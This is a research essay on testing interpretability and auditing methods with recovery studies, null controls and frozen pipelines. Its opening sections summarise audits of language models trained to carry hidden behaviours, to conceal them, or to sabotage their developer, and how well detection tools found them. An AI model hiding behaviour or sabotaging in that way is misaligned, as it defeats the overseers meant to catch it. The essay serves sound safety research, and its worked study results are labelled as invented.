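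Even when a behaviour has been planted in a model, researchers need to check that the model shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the comparison model. Only 7 passed. If a model hardly shows its behaviour, a tool's failure to find it may not be due to a flaw in the tool.

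Success rates on planted behaviours also don't measure false alarms, so an audit needs null controls. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but two controls are too few to rule out a substantial false alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

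### Whether planted mechanisms are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may differ from one a network learns in ordinary training. It may be simpler, separate from the rest of the network, or in an unusual place.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found good evidence for this. They studied 33 models whose creators had trained them on a narrow topic to plant a behaviour or a false belief. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the difference still revealed it. In a model that had learned to love cats, the difference corresponded to words like "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

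An agent with this information was more than twice as successful at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details. A naturally learned preference would probably not leave such an obvious trace in unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

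Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

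One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers instead taught the behaviour to a new model using the answers of an already trained one, and to 10.8% when they worked it into a normal stage of the model's training. This last method is probably the most realistic.

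Diluting the training data with unrelated examples did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, so there is no simple way to make a planted mechanism realistic. All these models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

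It would be better to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted, but then the cause is unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by editing prompts to find the cause. The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

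Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. The model predicted no better with access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders than from the conversation alone. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for instance, reports that the oracles beat every other interpretability method at uncovering secrets that models had learned to keep.

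Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. With a planted secret, an auditor can often succeed by looking for a concept active in the model but absent from the prompt. In natural cases, the cause is usually in the prompt already, and the auditor has to find out which part of it matters. The tools' output typically mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

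In this test, the tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the model had to predict. Nobody knows how much better than the baseline a perfect tool could have done. Even with these limits, the test shows that success with planted behaviours doesn't guarantee success with natural ones.

### Why failure counts for more than success

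Supporters of planted mechanisms, such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, or Gupta and colleagues, reply that a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the test is.

Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50% chance of being reliable on real networks. How much a test should change this estimate depends on how often reliable and unreliable methods pass it. The pass rates in this table are made up, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

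| Test | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Chance of reliability after passing | Chance of reliability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Realistic | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Artificially hard | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

On the easy test, a failure lowers the estimate by 39 percentage points and a success raises it by only 11, so failed recovery is much stronger evidence against a method than successful recovery is for it. On the artificially hard test, this asymmetry disappears and even reverses, because many good methods fail too. This may have happened to edge attribution patching in the InterpBench networks.

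One way to check whether a test is unfairly hard is to see whether another method passes it with the same access or less. In AuditBench, the agent that continued raw text from generated prompts found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. The behaviours could clearly be found, so the difficulty of the test does not explain why the first honesty-steering tool failed on those models. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a failure on those models is weak evidence against any particular tool.

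## Designing a recovery study for an interpretability claim

A method's average score on a benchmark is of limited help to someone who wants to know whether one particular network works in one particular way. Researchers can learn more by building the recovery study around the claim. For a claim such as "this network solves the task by algorithm A and not by algorithm B", they would take seven steps:

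1. Write down the rival explanations and the assumptions under which the planned tests can tell them apart.
2. Build several networks that use each rival, and null controls that use neither.
3. Match these networks to the target network in size, training and noise.
4. Freeze the whole pipeline, including every human judgement.
5. Run the pipeline without knowing which network is which.
6. Report the confusion matrix and the inversion matrix.
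7. Only then analyse the target, and check that it lies in the range where recovery worked.

The target comes last because researchers who already know its result have a reason to prefer whichever version of the pipeline supports it.

### Choosing rivals that the tests can separate

Suppose a network receives ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 and has to decide whether the list contains each number exactly once. It could sort the list and check that the result is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 (algorithm A). It could also check for duplicates (algorithm B), because a list of ten without duplicates must contain every number. Both algorithms always give the right answer, so we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses.

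Researchers have already built networks of both kinds. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva wrote four programs that sort and two that rely on duplicates. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their activations. Their score, congruity, is 1 if activation similarity cannot distinguish two programs' networks and 0 if it always can. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the others. It is therefore much easier to distinguish sorting from a search for duplicates than to distinguish two ways of sorting, and a claim should specify which distinction it makes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly recommends specifying which interventions a claim rests on and which differences the measurements cannot detect.

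The assumptions belong in the same document. In this example, researchers might assume that a sorting network holds the sorted list in a single layer, that a linear alignment map can find it there, and that the network does not run both algorithms in parallel. If it does run both, the question "A or B?" has no single right answer.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same operation. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

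The rival models should also be plausible. Wilson and Collins warn against strawmen and advise researchers to put as much effort into fitting the rivals as into fitting their favourite. For complex behaviour in language models, researchers often can't think of a credible rival. They can still plant algorithm A and run null controls, since neither requires a second theory. They can also build damaged versions of A, such as a network that sorts only the first nine numbers. Such a study can support the claim that the network uses something like A, but it cannot show that the network uses A rather than an unknown alternative.

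### Building and matching the networks

The study below and all its results are invented. It has 20 sorting networks, five from each of four programs, and 20 duplicate-finding networks, ten from each of two programs. Another 20 networks are null controls.

Networks with random weights would make poor null controls here because they cannot do the task, so anyone could identify them by their accuracy. A better control would solve the task in a third way. For example, it could replace each number x with 2ˣ and add the results. For a list of ten numbers, the total is 2,046 only if the list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. This method neither sorts the list nor compares its entries.

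*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other null controls, which researchers can use to test different questions: randomising a single block of the network, shuffling the labels, randomly rotating the activations, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. If a method still finds the sorted list after researchers randomise the block that supposedly produces it, the finding does not depend on what that block learned.

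Size is the easiest property to match. Sun and Toneva's networks had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, so they would match many small targets in size. Training is harder to match because these networks learned to imitate a program step by step, whereas the target learned from examples.

Error rates measured on built networks may therefore not carry over to trained ones, just as success with planted behaviours did not always carry over to natural ones. When Geng and colleagues pooled the circuits found by four discovery methods, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under resampling in 18.0% of pairs from pretrained models and 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench. The tasks and models also differed, so planting may not be the cause of this difference.

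Twenty networks per group leave considerable uncertainty. The table shows exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% intervals for a pipeline that identifies 90% of the sorting networks.

| Correct | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–94% |

Null controls need at least as many networks. Even if none of 20 controls produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%, researchers need 59 controls without a false alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

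The sample size in these calculations is the number of networks, so testing each network on 10,000 more lists makes its individual result more reliable but doesn't increase the sample size. Networks trained from the same program may share quirks. If all 20 sorting networks came from one program, the interval would apply to new training runs of that program but not to other ways of sorting.

Building enough small networks for a recovery study should be practical, since Sun and Toneva built 600. Analysts' time can be the larger constraint. If a person needs three hours per network, 60 networks take 180 hours, so researchers may have to automate more of the pipeline or accept wider intervals from fewer networks.

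For large models, building the rivals may take too much compute, but null controls usually don't. Méloux and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds require no retraining and at most one run of the network per input. Researchers who cannot run the full study can still measure false alarms.

### Freezing the pipeline and hiding the answers

Suppose the pipeline trains a linear alignment map for each algorithm and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new lists. It returns "sorting" if the IIA for sorting is at least 0.8 and at least 0.1 higher than the IIA for duplicates. It returns "duplicates" in the reverse case and "neither" otherwise. The researchers fix these thresholds in advance, along with the layers, the prompts, the number of random seeds and the size of the maps.

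The choice of score matters as much as the thresholds. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a medical model that flags urgent cases. Several components seem important when the auditors measure the probability of the answer "urgent", but the effect vanishes or reverses when they measure how much more likely the model is to answer "urgent" than "not urgent". Researchers who chose the score after seeing the results could report either conclusion.

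If a person decides which layers to search or what a feature means, that decision is part of the pipeline too. The researchers should write down what analysts may look at, how long they have and how they settle disagreements. Otherwise the recovery rate describes only the software, even though the published claim also depends on the analysts' judgement.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, has a useful rule for making such commitments credible. Developers should report which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. An interpretability team could similarly register a commitment to withdraw its claim if more than 20% of the null controls are classified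 as "sorting".

Before the analysts start, a colleague gives the networks random names and removes anything that reveals their origin, such as the original file names. Architecture can also reveal a network's origin. If every sorting network has six layers and every duplicate-finding network has three, analysts can guess the answer without understanding how either kind works. The groups therefore have to match one another in architecture, as well as the target.

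### What the result should do to a reader's confidence

Here are the invented results. Each row contains 20 networks.

| How the network works | Pipeline returned "sorting" | "Duplicates" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Powers of two (null control) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the pipeline returned "sorting" for 90% of the sorting networks and 5% of the duplicate-finding ones. If only these two algorithms were possible and both were equally likely beforehand, a network with this result would have a probability of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%, of actually sorting.

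The null controls change that. The pipeline also returned "sorting" for 40% of the networks that use powers of two. If all three algorithms were equally likely beforehand, the probability is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 67%

The full inversion matrix, rounded to whole percentages, is as follows.

| Pipeline returned | Network sorts | Looks for duplicates | Uses powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
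| "Sorting" | 67% | 4% | 30% |
| "Duplicates" | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| "Neither" | 8% | 15% | 77% |

A result of "sorting" is still strong evidence against duplicates, because sorting networks produce it 18 times as often as duplicates networks do. But they produce it only 2.25 times as often as the null controls do. A reader who, before seeing the result, gives some third method a 50% chance and sorting and duplicates 25% each should end up at only 51% for sorting. The 51% figure also assumes that the null controls resemble whatever third method the target might use.

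Because the sample is small, the exact 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 19% to 64%. With equal starting probabilities and the other rates held fixed, the 67% could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The researchers should report this range along with the matrix.

The calculation also shows that reducing false alarms would improve the pipeline more than raising the recovery rate. Identifying every sorting network would raise the probability only from 67% to 69%, while cutting false alarms among the null controls from 40% to 10% would raise it to 86%. A team that published only its recovery rate would probably work on raising that rate instead.

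### Tuning a method to its test

Suppose all eight false alarms had an IIA of 0.86 or lower. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.87 would eliminate them, and the pipeline would still identify 16 of the 20 sorting networks. The probability that a "sorting" result is correct seems to rise to 94%.

But the researchers chose the new threshold because it worked on these 60 networks, so they have to test it on new ones without changing it. Suppose the pipeline again identifies 16 of 20 sorting networks and mistakes one duplicate-finding network for a sorting one, but now also returns "sorting" for 4 of 20 new null controls. The probability that a "sorting" result is correct is then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05 + 0.20), or about 76%. The higher threshold helped, but much less than it first seemed to.

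The same thing can happen to a whole field when everyone develops methods on one public set of test networks. Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether information from the test could have influenced training, settings or prompts, and confirming suspicious results on stricter or partly private test sets. For planted algorithms, an even better remedy is to write new programs and build new networks from them. Researchers can use one batch for development and set another aside until the end. If they can't build a second batch of rivals, they can at least make new null controls from the target itself, since no earlier method can have been tuned to those controls.

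### Analysing the target

Wilson and Collins advise researchers to check, after fitting real data, that the estimates fall within the range where recovery was good, and to repeat the recovery study if they don't. For a network, researchers can compare its size, accuracy and pipeline scores with those of the networks in the recovery study.

Suppose the pipeline returns "sorting" for the target with an IIA of 0.93, which is within the range of 0.87 to 0.97 for the correctly identified sorting networks. The target has four layers, which is also within the range of the test networks. But it gets 6% of lists wrong, while no test network gets more than 4% wrong, so the 76% doesn't quite apply. The researchers should build noisier networks and run the frozen pipeline on them before they publish a probability for the target.

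The range check covers only the properties that somebody measures, so a pass is a modest reassurance.

Claims about frontier models are harder to test because nobody can build a network of that size that is known to use algorithm A throughout. As a partial substitute, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides 35 models trained on natural language with known computational units at every layer. These are closer to a real language model than a network that only checks lists of numbers, and researchers could use them to test whether a method finds the right units. But knowing the units doesn't establish which algorithm a model uses, so researchers couldn't use these models alone to check whether a method can tell A from B.

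Another option is to study a smaller model that works the same way. Sun and Toneva tried this with indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agreed with earlier circuit studies, which had found a consistent circuit across Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. If a large and a small model share an algorithm, researchers can run the recovery study on the small one. But the largest of these models had fewer than three billion parameters, and two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The method therefore needs its own recovery tests before researchers rely on it for a frontier model.

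Most of the procedure is feasible without a matched network. A team can write down the rivals, freeze the pipeline, hide from the analysts which networks are trained and which are randomised, and report how often it gets the same finding from the randomised ones. But it can't calculate an inversion matrix for the frontier model. It can report that the method recovered A in small networks and that its finding on the large model beat the null controls, but it has no basis for converting these results into a reliability figure such as 90%.

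### How present practice compares

Current papers rarely complete even the first step. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support a causal claim. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions behind the claim.

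Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but this adds almost nothing because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section of the main text.

The second audit is more useful for showing why the frozen pipeline should include human judgement. Two coders with the same instructions agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, and chance alone would have produced much of that agreement.

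Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, offer a test or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed. Recovery studies could supply many of the tests. The first two columns of this table follow Lin and Liu, and the third suggests networks or data that could check each assumption.

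| Method | Assumption that the usual score leaves untested | Possible test case |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The effect does not flow through a parallel pathway | A network with a planted backup mechanism |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | The feature does not consist of simpler features | Activations made from known features that often occur together |
| Causal abstraction | The search has not produced a false alignment | A network that solves the task by another algorithm |
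| Probing with ablation | A small part of the network holds the concept | A network trained to spread the concept widely |

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer a more demanding test of a single explanation. They treat the explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must then hold for all but a small share ε of inputs:

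- **Prefix equivalence**: if the program runs from the start, its state after each step matches the network's.
- **Component equivalence**: if a single step starts from the network's actual state, its result matches the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability**: if the program carries out the first few steps and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
- **Component replaceability**: if the program replaces only one step, the output stays the same.

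Checking single steps isn't enough because small errors can accumulate, as they can when ACDC removes edges one at a time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The network takes ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and outputs whether any of the 32 true/false combinations of five variables satisfies them all. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test different combinations, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

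They compared two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any combination from its own list works. The other uses decision trees, which also allow a working combination to make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits for the error rates.

| | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
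| Network's answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple account fits the network's answers slightly better, but it is clearly worse at describing what happens inside the network. This is a good argument for checking internal states as well as outputs.

The test still leaves researchers some choices that a recovery study would fix in advance. For the first layer, the error is below 0.004% if "x or y" counts as the same condition as "y or x", and up to 84.9% if it doesn't. Treating them as the same is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference. Palumbo and colleagues also had to make a less obvious choice, which was to set the replaced neurons to unusually high values. Without this, replacement changed up to 24.9% of the answers under the decision-tree account.

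The axioms also provide no standard for judging an error rate of 18%. The estimate is precise because it uses tens of thousands of test formulas, but they were all run on the same network. To find out whether 18% is low, researchers could build networks that solve 2-SAT in another way, for example by following chains of implications, and apply the same explanation to them. If its error rate on those networks is 90%, the original 18% is strong support for the explanation, but if it is 25%, the test barely distinguishes a network that fits the explanation from one that doesn't.

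Proposed standards are moving in this direction. Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines would require a method to recover known mechanisms, where these exist, before anyone applies it to an opaque model. The guidelines also include null baselines and preregistered tests. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present sparse autoencoder features as one workable approximation rather than as the network's true features.

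Some researchers object that the field is too young for standards and that its techniques change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, and that early guidelines can be revised. The objection applies less to recovery studies than to a fixed list of approved methods, because a recovery study can test a new method as easily as an old one. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is reasonable because a researcher who is still looking for a hypothesis has no claim to test yet and can design the study later.
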